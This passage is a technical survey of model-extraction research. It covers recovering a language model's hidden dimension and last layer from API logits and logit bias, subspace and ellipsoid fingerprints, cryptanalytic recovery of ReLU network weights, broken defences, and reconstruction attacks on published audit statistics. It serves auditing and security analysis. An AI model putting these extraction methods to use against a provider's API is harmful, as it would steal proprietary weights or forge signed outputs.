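Carlini and colleagues discuss several other defences. A provider can add noise to the logits, though this makes the outputs less useful, or limit how many logit-bias queries a customer can send for one prompt. It can also disguise the hidden dimension by adding extra columns to **W** and feeding them random numbers. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't help, since they found the hidden dimension of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA just as easily at 4 or 8 bits as at 16.

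### When the subspace is the fingerprint

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000.

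Their best guess for the hidden dimension was 4,096, since designers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty outputs would have been enough to inflate the estimate. The first reason isn't very strong, because the hidden dimension of babbage-002 turned out to be 1,536, which isn't a power of two. They then inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models of that width, though the total could be much higher if each token passes through only part of the network.

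They see this leak mainly as useful to auditors, because the subspace identifies the model. They found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in the subspaces of the checkpoints before and after it. The subspace also helps auditors explain changes in a model. If the logits change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer.

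Yang and Wu (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs*, turn this into a black-box fingerprint. They test whether the outputs of a suspected copy lie in the subspace of the original model. In a second test, they reconstruct a joint subspace for the two models, which lets them detect copies modified by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a form of retraining that adjusts relatively few parameters.

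Publishing this kind of fingerprint would reveal the same information about the last layer that Carlini and colleagues extracted from ada and babbage, a matrix **W** · **G**. To describe the subspace, the publisher has to provide h independent vectors that lie in it, or something equivalent, and any such set of vectors forms a matrix of this kind. An owner who wants to keep the last layer private can still use the method, but only if she keeps the subspace secret and compares suspect models with it privately.

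Publishing the subspace would also let people learn more from each further query. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference, so someone who knows the subspace needs to find only two logits to compute the other two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that knowing the subspace reduces the API calls needed for a complete output from at least 20,000 to about 800. They add that one person could do the initial work and share the result with everyone. A published fingerprint can therefore reduce the number of queries the public needs, even though it contains only what queries could have revealed.

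Finlayson and colleagues don't think any of this calls for more secretive APIs. They argue that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers benefit from being able to detect unannounced changes to a model. This is a reasonable case for allowing the leak, but it doesn't support a claim that nothing leaks.

### The ellipsoid inside the subspace

The logits obey a second constraint, which is much harder to extract. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* explains that it comes from the normalisation step before the last layer. For a vector x, RMSNorm computes

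x / √(ε + mean(x²))

where mean(x²) is the average of the squared entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result has a length of almost exactly √h, however long x was, so all the normalised vectors lie on a sphere. The model then rescales each entry, may add a constant vector, and multiplies by **W**. These operations stretch, rotate and shift the sphere, which turns it into an ellipsoid.

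Suppose the toy model normalised its hidden vectors to length one. The squares of the first two logits would then add up to 1 in every answer. For example, the hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) would give the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2), and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The answer (1, 2, 3, −1) from the first table lies in the model's plane, but the squares of its first two logits add up to 5, so the normalised model could never produce it. Someone who knows only the plane can invent vectors in it, but nearly all of them will fail this second test.

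The test clearly separates real models. The paper compares outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the subspace of every other model. Each model's outputs were always closest to its own ellipsoid, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

Recovering the ellipsoid from outputs takes far more data than recovering the subspace. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown numbers, and each answer supplies one equation. A hidden dimension of 4,096 therefore requires about 8.4 million answers, compared with 4,096 for the subspace. If the API reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time, each answer takes a number of queries proportional to h. The prompts also have to get longer as the supply of short ones runs out, which adds a factor of log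 h. The total is O(h³ log h) queries, so doubling the hidden dimension requires slightly more than eight times as many.

The attacker then has to solve about h²/2 equations with as many unknowns, where h is the hidden dimension. The usual methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, O(h⁶), so doubling the hidden dimension makes the calculation take 64 times as long. The paper demonstrates recovery on a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from tests with up to 256 dimensions, it estimates that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but advises treating such figures with caution.

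At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries alone would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper's highest estimate, about $16.5 million, is for a hypothetical model with the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4-turbo's prices.

An attacker who succeeded would know **W** only up to a rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting a sphere leaves it unchanged, so the ellipsoid doesn't show how the original vectors were oriented. Knowing this much reduces the number of unknowns in **G** from h² to about h²/2.

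### What a secret key implies for publishing logits

The paper proposes using the ellipsoid as a secret key. In ordinary message authentication, the sender uses a key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match. Here, a vector of log-probabilities serves as both message and tag, and anyone who knows the ellipsoid can check whether the vector lies on it. If the law required providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party, that party could help settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output.

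This key contains information about the weights because it is computed from **W** and the normalisation parameters. The trusted third party would therefore receive part of what the owner wants to protect, and could forge outputs as well as verify them. Each complete logit vector an auditor publishes also gives readers one more point on the secret ellipsoid.

Readers who have fewer than h vectors learn part of the subspace and a lower limit on the hidden dimension. With slightly more than h, they usually learn the hidden dimension itself and the last layer up to **G**. An audit with 5,000 prompts would provide enough vectors to do this for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

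The ellipsoid stays safe until many more vectors are published. With fewer than about h²/2 vectors in general position, many different ellipsoids pass through all the published points, and a reader with no other knowledge of the weights can't tell which is right, however fast her computer. Beyond that number, only the difficulty of the calculation protects the ellipsoid. O(h⁶) is a weak guarantee by the standards of cryptography, where attacks on a good key become exponentially harder as the key gets longer. The paper also can't rule out a shortcut that produces new points without finding the whole ellipsoid, so it claims "forgery resistance" rather than unforgeability. The dollar estimates offer no protection here, because they are the cost of collecting vectors that the auditor would be giving away.

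Even a small archive of complete vectors can weaken the signature. A forger could pick genuine vectors whose most likely tokens form a sentence and present them in that order as the model's answer. Each vector would pass the test. The paper suggests that the verifier could either keep a database of everything the provider has produced or check whether each vector fits the text that supposedly came before it. Such a check is possible because log-probabilities contain so much information about the prompt that another model can learn to reconstruct it.

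Another reason for caution about publishing logits is that they can reveal information about the prompt, which may include confidential instructions that the provider adds to every request. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 logits were enough to predict, with better than chance accuracy, many attributes of the input that the user had not asked about.

An auditor can prevent the rank calculation from revealing the hidden dimension, h, by publishing the scores of only a few tokens. If she always reports the same 100 tokens, **Q** has 100 rows and its rank can't exceed 100, whether h is 1,024 or 8,192. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker needs the logits of more than h tokens to find h this way. A fingerprint may not need more than 100 tokens anyway. The scores could still reveal something about **W**, since the way they vary together also depends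 on it.

### Which APIs still expose these values

Whether the public can repeat any of this depends on what providers return, and the research literature doesn't establish what they return in late 2026. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, whose prices date from September 2025, describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and then only for a handful of models and with workarounds. The paper mentions this in passing rather than surveying providers' documentation.

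The same paper assumes that customers can use logit bias to find the log-probability of any token through OpenAI's API, but Carlini and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Both may be right if the paper means the slower method, in which customers adjust the bias and note when the model's answer changes. Otherwise, OpenAI's interfaces may differ from one another or may have changed again.

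Logit bias matters more to the attack than log-probabilities do. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to recover complete outputs from an API without logit bias, whereas removing log-probabilities only raised the cost. They estimated that obtaining the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between $410 and $2,724 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. A defender who says that published logits contain only what the public could have obtained should therefore check whether and when the API accepted logit bias for that model.

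## How much of a whole network queries can recover

The layers before the last are much harder to recover, but researchers have recovered every layer of some small networks from queries alone. An owner who says that a fingerprint reveals "nothing beyond what queries reveal" may therefore be conceding that it could reveal a lot about the weights.

### Copying behaviour and copying weights

An attacker may only want a model that does the same job. She can get one by *distillation*, which means collecting the original model's answers and training a new model, the student, to reproduce them. The student's weights may be entirely different from the original's.

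A stricter goal is a *functionally equivalent* model, which gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, allow for small errors. They call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if, for an input x drawn at random from some set,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, for example, the outputs may differ by more than 0.001 on at most 1% of inputs.

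The strictest goal is to recover the weights themselves, and a student network can imitate a model closely without recovering its weights. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, trained a network with about 407,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They trained students on its answers to the same 60,000 images. The students reproduced those answers with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but on pictures of clothing the error was about 5. The reconstructed weights were also mostly wrong, with an average cosine distance of 0.72 from the true ones, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

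Beiser and colleagues solved this problem with better queries. They made two noisy copies of each image, one with a random amount added to every pixel and one with a random amount subtracted. With these 180,000 queries, the average distance fell to 0.000000025. The same number of queries with rotated or flipped images still left some neurons almost completely wrong.

### Differences that no query can detect

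As with the last layer, queries can't determine the exact weights of earlier layers. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by an outgoing weight.

If the owner swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, and nobody can learn from queries which one the owner used.

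The owner can also rescale a neuron without changing what it contributes to the next layer. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the inputs 4 and 3, it computes 2 × 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 and contributes 3 × 6 = 18. If the owner multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by c = 2 and divides the outgoing weight by 2, the neuron computes 4 × 4 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 12 and still contributes 1.5 × 12 = 18. For the inputs 0 and 3, the two versions compute −2 and −4, and ReLU turns both into 0.

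This works for any positive c but not for a negative one. With c = −1, the neuron would compute −6 for the inputs 4 and 3 and contribute nothing.

These symmetries protect very little of a network. A ReLU network the size of Beiser and colleagues' would have 512 undetermined scale factors among its 407,000 weights, or about 0.1%. Recording the order of its neurons would take about 3,900 bits, compared with 13 million for the weights at 32 bits each. An attacker can choose any order and scale and still get a working copy, so researchers count a network as recovered if they know its weights up to neuron order and scale.

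More changes are undetectable if the API returns only the most likely class, such as "dog" or "car". Biswas, Ojha and colleagues point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that an owner could then double every output, or add the same amount to all of them, without changing any answer.

### How a change of slope exposes a neuron

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare a neural network to a cipher whose secret key is the weights. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that protect the key from attackers who choose the inputs, whereas developers design networks to be accurate. The researchers argue that it would therefore be surprising if networks resisted such attacks.

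Their method relies on ReLU networks being *piecewise linear*. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's output changes at a constant rate when an input changes. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly, and the size of the change depends on that neuron's weights.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two terms, 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5). The first term is the neuron from the previous example. At the input (1, 3), the value inside the first ReLU is 0, while the second neuron is active and adds 1 to the slope in each direction.

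On one side of this point the first neuron is inactive, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are both 1. On the other side it is active, so they are 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 and 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The attacker measures both pairs of slopes by changing the inputs slightly. Subtracting the first pair from the second cancels the second neuron's contribution and leaves (6, −3).

She now knows the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The factor of 3 doesn't matter, because she can choose any scale. If she takes the weights to be 2 and −1, the bias must be 1, because the neuron's sum is 0 at (1, 3). But she doesn't yet know which side is active, so the weights could also be −2 and 1 with a bias of −1. She needs more queries to determine the sign.

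To find a point where a neuron switches, an attacker compares the slopes at the two ends of a line. If they differ, at least one neuron switches in between, and she can locate the point by repeatedly halving the line. Once she has the whole first layer, she can compute its outputs herself and attack the second layer the same way.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. On average, half of the neurons in a layer output 0 for a given input, so each switching point reveals only some of the weights behind it, and the attacker has to combine many partial results. Errors also grow with each layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer becomes one in ten thousand in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov solve this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits.

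"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (2020) describes an attack that extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. No weight was off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. But the attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs and sees the complete output, and that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers.

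### Deeper networks and unknown architectures

The number of queries the 2020 attack needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but finding the signs could take exponential time. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs, far too many to test.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removes this obstacle. Its method handles each neuron separately. The attacker nudges the input in the direction that affects the neuron most, then in the opposite direction, compares the two outputs, and takes a majority vote over many switching points. Applying the paper's techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Other groups later built these methods into end-to-end attacks and extended them to deeper layers, as Chen, Tang and colleagues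 (2026) describe in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*.

Keeping the architecture secret doesn't stop such attacks on small networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and try to continue the attack with each guess. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in zeros, because the extra neurons don't exist. If the guess is too low, their test for the signs fails.

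In one study, researchers recovered the right architecture for every network they tested. On a network with three hidden layers, their faster method took 18.7 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds for an attack that was given the architecture. The two used about the same number of queries.

Recovered weights can also reveal the architecture of a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of the nonzero weights to work out the size and spacing of the patches. It reports exact results for every model tested, whether the attacker sees complete outputs or only labels.

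Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought their only fundamental assumption was that the activation function is piecewise linear. Biswas and colleagues later studied Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, so negative inputs still affect a neuron's output. In their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The advantage didn't hold for every network and layer, and their method also used internal information. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an attack on deep networks with non-linear activation functions, so the assumption of piecewise linearity may not be fundamental either.

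### When the API returns only a label

An API that returns only the most likely class hides the slopes, but an attacker can still find inputs where the answer changes from one class to another. These inputs form a boundary that is flat as long as no neuron switches and may bend where one does. She can follow the boundary with repeated queries and use its bends much as she would use changes of slope. Each answer gives her little information, at most 3.3 bits with ten classes.

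*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first hard-label attack that produces a functionally equivalent ReLU network. Its experiments covered networks with up to 100,000 parameters and took several hours on a single processor core. But the attack's running time grows exponentially. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a method they described as polynomial in both time and queries.

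Their demonstration did not carry out the whole attack under realistic conditions. They left out the time the attacker needs to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, a step they said would take weeks if done naively. According to Chen, Tang and colleagues, the demonstration also used gradients or neuron labels from inside the network. Biswas and colleagues, who built on the same code, state that several stages of their own attack also use gradients, hidden values and true weights that a real API would not provide.

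Chen, Tang and colleagues replaced the slow step with a comparison that took about a minute for 2,000 bends, instead of an estimated 847 hours. They then attacked a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only the labels it returned. They recovered the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third, up to sign and scale.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Target | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
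| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Complete outputs | One hidden layer, 100,480 weights | 3 million | All weights, with errors up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Complete outputs | Two hidden layers, 4,020 weights | 370,000 | All weights, with errors up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Shen and colleagues | Complete outputs, unknown architecture | Two hidden layers, 54,912 weights | 8.4 million | Architecture and weights, with output errors up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
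| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | First layer of the 64-neuron network, 4,096 weights | 21 million | Whole layer up to sign and scale |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | Second layer of the same network | 1.8 billion | Whole layer up to sign and scale |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | Third layer of the same network | 4.9 billion | 26 of 64 neurons up to sign and scale |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | Two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion | Both layers, with errors up to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

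Researchers disagree about whether label-only extraction is really polynomial, and Ito, Miura and Todo ask the question in the title of their CRYPTO 2026 paper. An attacker can isolate a neuron only if she sees it switch, so neurons that are active for every input she tries are a problem. If the number of queries needed to see them switch grows exponentially with depth, so does the number needed for the whole attack. Ito and colleagues propose handling these neurons by using information from several layers at once. The table covers only three layers of one network, so it can't settle the question, but the number of queries rose almost ninetyfold from the first layer to the second.

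### Defences that researchers have tested

Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences these attacks measure, but an attacker can sometimes get around this by making larger changes to the input. Suppose an API rounds to two decimal places and the true slope is 7. Changing the input by 0.0001 changes the output by 0.0007, which usually disappears in the rounding. Changing the input by 0.5 changes the output by 3.5, so the attacker still gets the slope to within 0.02, provided that no neuron switches between the two inputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack using such larger steps has already overcome rounding.

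The defence TraintoDefend changes how the owner trains the network. It penalises differences between the weights of selected neurons, so that the neurons become similar. Similar neurons are meant to switch together, which mixes up their contributions to the change of slope. TraintoDefend's designers reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

Wu and colleagues found that similar neurons don't necessarily switch together. The earlier attack failed because it merged similar neurons, treating two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed. Wu and colleagues instead compared all the available weights and the bias, which raised the share of neurons recovered in the protected layer from 0% to 100% on six small digit-recognition networks.

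Their result doesn't cover defences that operate while the model is in use, such as limiting the number of queries or blocking suspicious ones. These defences would hinder a label-only attack that needs billions of queries much more than they would hinder the attack on a last layer.

### Why these attacks don't reach production language models

None of these attacks targets a transformer, and Shen and colleagues (September 2026) list "more complex architectures" among the open problems. So no one has demonstrated how to recover a production language model's weights from its answers, except for those of the last layer.

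The slope method is hard to apply to language models. It requires tiny changes to the input, but a language model's API accepts only whole tokens, so a querier can't move the input one-millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The method also relies on the network being piecewise linear. Transformers wouldn't be, even if all their neurons used ReLU, because they multiply values computed from the input by one another and apply softmax and normalisation inside the network.

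Low precision and limited access also make language models harder to recover. Providers usually run them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, whereas the 2020 attack used 64-bit numbers, and often return only sampled text. Language models are also much larger. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has nearly 6,000 times as many weights as the image classifier, which has 1.2 million.

Better methods may overcome some of these obstacles, as they did with unknown architectures. The current lack of an attack is therefore evidence that extraction is difficult, but not proof that it is impossible.

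### Networks that are provably hard to learn

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth, even one that can query a network at any point and get back the exact value. The proof assumes that at least one of two mathematical problems, decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors, is hard. Both assumptions are widely used in cryptography.

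An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs. To learn a network, it only has to produce a function that approximates the network with a mean squared error of at most 1/16 on normally distributed inputs. The theorem therefore rules out efficient close imitation as well as efficient recovery of the weights. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, six hidden layers are enough for this result to hold. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that queries do suffice to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer efficiently.

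The proof uses a network with a cryptographic key hidden in its weights. A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key and a string of bits and returns one bit. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish its answers from coin flips, even by choosing the inputs. A ReLU network with a few layers can compute such a function. If an algorithm could learn this network from queries, it could predict the answers to new inputs, so the function would not be pseudorandom.

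A network accepts any real number, however, and an attacker might learn more by sending 0.001 than by sending 0 or 1. To prevent this, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues add layers that turn positive inputs into 1 and negative ones into 0. The conversion fails for inputs very close to zero, so they subtract a penalty that forces the output to 0 in those cases:

F(z) = ReLU(f(sign(z)) − bad(z))

Here f is the pseudorandom function, sign(z) is the string of bits and bad(z) is the penalty, which doesn't depend on the key. Anyone who knows the single bit f(sign(z)) can compute F(z). Querying F on real numbers therefore reveals no more than querying f on strings of bits. This also defeats the slope method, since every slope an attacker can measure depends on the key only through that one bit.

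The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every network of this depth, and its hard cases are networks designed to be hard. The successful attacks worked on networks with random or ordinarily trained weights, so they don't contradict the theorem. Because the theorem doesn't establish that trained models resemble the hard cases, an owner can't use it to show that her model is safe.

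### What answers determine and what anyone can compute

A network's answers can determine its weights even when nobody can compute the weights from them. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a theorem by Fefferman that, under suitable assumptions, a network's parameters can be reconstructed from exact knowledge of the function it computes. Exact knowledge means knowing the output for every input with unlimited precision, which no finite transcript can provide.

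If a network hides a key, a short transcript of its answers is enough in principle to identify that key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and an attacker has 200 one-bit answers. A wrong key would match all of them with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that match is about 2⁻⁷², and the right key is almost certainly the only one that fits. But an attacker who tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and if the function is pseudorandom, there is no feasible shortcut.

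As with the RSA-encrypted message, the key counts as revealed when measured by mutual information, but no real attacker can recover it. Anyone who claims that weights stay private therefore has to specify whether the limit is on what the answers determine or on what somebody could feasibly compute from them.

An ordinary audit of a large language model doesn't collect enough data to determine all the weights. Suppose an auditor has complete logits for 5,000 prompts from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Once she knows the last layer, each answer gives her only 4,096 further numbers, or about 20 million in total, while the remaining layers contain almost 7 billion weights. She would need at least 1.7 million answers to have as many numbers as unknown weights. With fewer, she could still learn some facts about the earlier layers, but she couldn't reconstruct all their weights unless she already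 knew a great deal about them.

This limit applies only to the auditor's transcript. Customers can keep sending prompts as long as they can pay, so the difficulty of the computation is the main limit on what they could learn about the earlier layers. For transformers, the evidence for that difficulty is that no attack is known, and no theorem rules one out.

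## What averages and summary statistics keep

By the data-processing inequality, publishing summaries can't reveal more about the weights than publishing the raw answers would. The summary claim is that it reveals less, but how much less depends on the statistic. Some statistics expose the whole last layer, while others probably contain very little about the weights and still identify the model.

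### A covariance matrix can expose the last layer

Suppose an auditor collects complete logits for a few thousand prompts and publishes only their *covariance matrix*. Each entry shows how the logits of two tokens vary together. For each prompt, she subtracts each token's average logit from its logit and multiplies the two differences. She then averages these products over all the prompts, so no individual answer appears in the matrix.

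Let **q**ᵢ be the logits for prompt i and **x**ᵢ the hidden vector that produced them, so that **q**ᵢ = **W** · **x**ᵢ. If **m** is the average hidden vector, the average logit vector is **W** · **m**, and each answer differs from it by **W** · (**x**ᵢ − **m**). For n prompts, the covariance matrix is therefore

**C**_q = (1/n) Σ **W** · (**x**ᵢ − **m**) · (**x**ᵢ − **m**)ᵀ · **W**ᵀ = **W** · **C**_x · **W**ᵀ

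where **C**_x is the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors. **W** moves outside the sum because it is the same for every prompt.

Each column of **C**_q is **W** times some vector, so it lies in the same h-dimensional space as the answers. If **W** has rank h and the hidden vectors vary in all h directions, the columns span that space. The rank of **C**_q then equals the hidden dimension h, as it does for a table of raw answers.

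The last layer of the earlier toy model has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the covariance matrix of its hidden vectors has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the covariance matrix of its logits is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Token 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

The third row is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference, so a reader who has never seen an answer can tell that the hidden dimension is two.

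With real data, she would split the matrix into perpendicular directions and keep those with significant variance. Side by side, these directions form a matrix **W** · **G**, which Carlini and colleagues extracted from ada and babbage.

The auditor needs at least h + 1 prompts for this, because subtracting the average removes one dimension from the data. For models with LayerNorm, subtracting the average also lowers the rank to h − 1, as subtracting one answer from the others does. Rounding hides weak directions more easily in the matrix than in raw answers, because a direction in which the logits vary 1,000 times less than in another has a variance a million times smaller. The auditor would therefore have to publish the matrix quite precisely to expose every direction.

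A covariance matrix can be larger than the data it summarises. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion, while 5,000 complete answers contain 160 million numbers. An auditor might therefore publish only the *principal components*, the directions in which the logits vary most. Each component also lies in the space spanned by the columns of **W**, so publishing 100 of them reveals 100 of that space's 4,096 dimensions.

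The rank calculation doesn't work on the covariance matrix of the probabilities, because softmax is not linear and the probabilities for different prompts don't lie in an h-dimensional space. This doesn't mean that the matrix is safe.

### What a single average reveals

A single average reveals much less. The toy model's three answers in the earlier example were (1, 2, 3, −1), (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 7, −3), and their average is (2, 2.67, 4.67, −0.67). This vector lies in the model's plane, since its third entry is the sum of the first two and its fourth is their difference. But a reader who has only this vector can't discover that pattern, because one vector is compatible with any hidden dimension.

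The average can still identify a model whose last layer is known. Anyone with an open model's weights can check whether the average lies in that model's subspace, just as they can with a single answer.

Averaging removes the second constraint on the logits, the ellipsoid. In the normalised version of the toy model, the squares of the first two logits always add to 1. The hidden vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both satisfy this, but the squares of their average, (0.7, 0.7), add to 0.98. An average of different points on an ellipsoid always lies inside it, so an averaged answer doesn't give an attacker the equation that a complete answer would.

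Publishing many averages is riskier than publishing one, because a reader can treat each average as if it were an answer. An auditor might publish a separate average for each combination of topic, language and month. With 50 topics, 20 languages and five months, the reader would have 5,000 vectors, enough to calculate the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA if the averages are precise and vary in enough directions.

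### Recovering one answer from two averages

Two averages can also reveal a single answer if they cover nearly the same prompts. Suppose an auditor reports that the logit of "yes" exceeds the logit of "no" by 0.40 on average over 100 prompts, then adds one prompt and reports an average of 0.41 over 101. The totals are 100 × 0.40 = 40 and 101 × 0.41 = 41.41. Subtracting the first from the second, which is known as *differencing*, gives a gap of 1.41 for the new prompt.

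The calculation assumes the averages are exact. If the auditor rounded them to two decimal places, the first total could be off by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.505, so the new gap could be from about 0.4 to 2.4. With four decimal places, the uncertainty falls to about 0.01 in either direction.

If an auditor publishes an updated average logit vector after each new prompt, readers can use differencing to recover every entry of each new answer, up to rounding. If she adds prompts in batches of 100 instead, readers can recover only the average of each batch, but each of those averages still gives them another vector in the column space of **W**.

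### Reconstructing answers from overlapping statistics

Readers can also recover individual logits from statistics that overlap in more complicated ways. Suppose the auditor records one token's logit on each of three prompts and publishes only the sum for each pair. The sums are 5 for the first and second prompts, 7 for the first and third, and 6 for the second and third. The three logits must be 3, 2 and 4, respectively.

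Dinur and Nissim showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that such reconstruction can work even when the statistics are inaccurate. They modelled a database as a string of n secret bits and let an attacker ask how many bits in any chosen subset are 1. In an audit, each bit might record whether the model refused a prompt, and each statistic would be the number of refusals in a group of prompts.

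*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two attacks from that work. The first uses a published count of refusals for every possible group of prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts and each count is off by at most 5. The attacker looks for any list of refusals that agrees with every count to within 5.

Such a list must be right about at least 80 prompts. If it were wrong about more than 20, more than 10 of those errors would be in the same direction. For instance, it might miss more than 10 refusals. One of the published counts covers exactly the prompts where it missed them. The true count for those prompts is more than 10 and the attacker's list gives 0, so the published count can't be within 5 of both.

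This attack is impractical because 100 prompts have 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups. The second attack uses random groups, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to n. The attacker assigns each prompt a value between 0 and 1 so that the values fit the counts, using linear programming, an efficient way to find numbers that satisfy many inequalities. She then rounds each value to 0 or 1, which recovers most of the bits if the errors in the counts are well below √n. For 10,000 prompts, the errors must be well below 100, or 1% of the total.

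An auditor who publishes exact counts easily meets this condition. She is then protected mainly by publishing few statistics or ones that don't overlap much. Counts for combinations of attributes can be enough, so the groups don't have to be random. Cohen and colleagues give the example of counting people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. An audit report that broke down refusals by topic, language and length would contain similar counts. Histograms, which assign each record to a single category, are harder to exploit. Adding relatively little noise can give them *differential privacy*, a formal limit on what they reveal about any one record.

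The method also works on real numbers such as logits. Some of Cohen's group used it to attack Diffix, a family of commercial systems for publishing statistics while protecting the underlying data. They believe this was the first successful reconstruction of data from a commercial system designed to prevent it. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports simulations in which the accuracy of the reconstruction depended on the number of records, the size of the errors and the number of queries.

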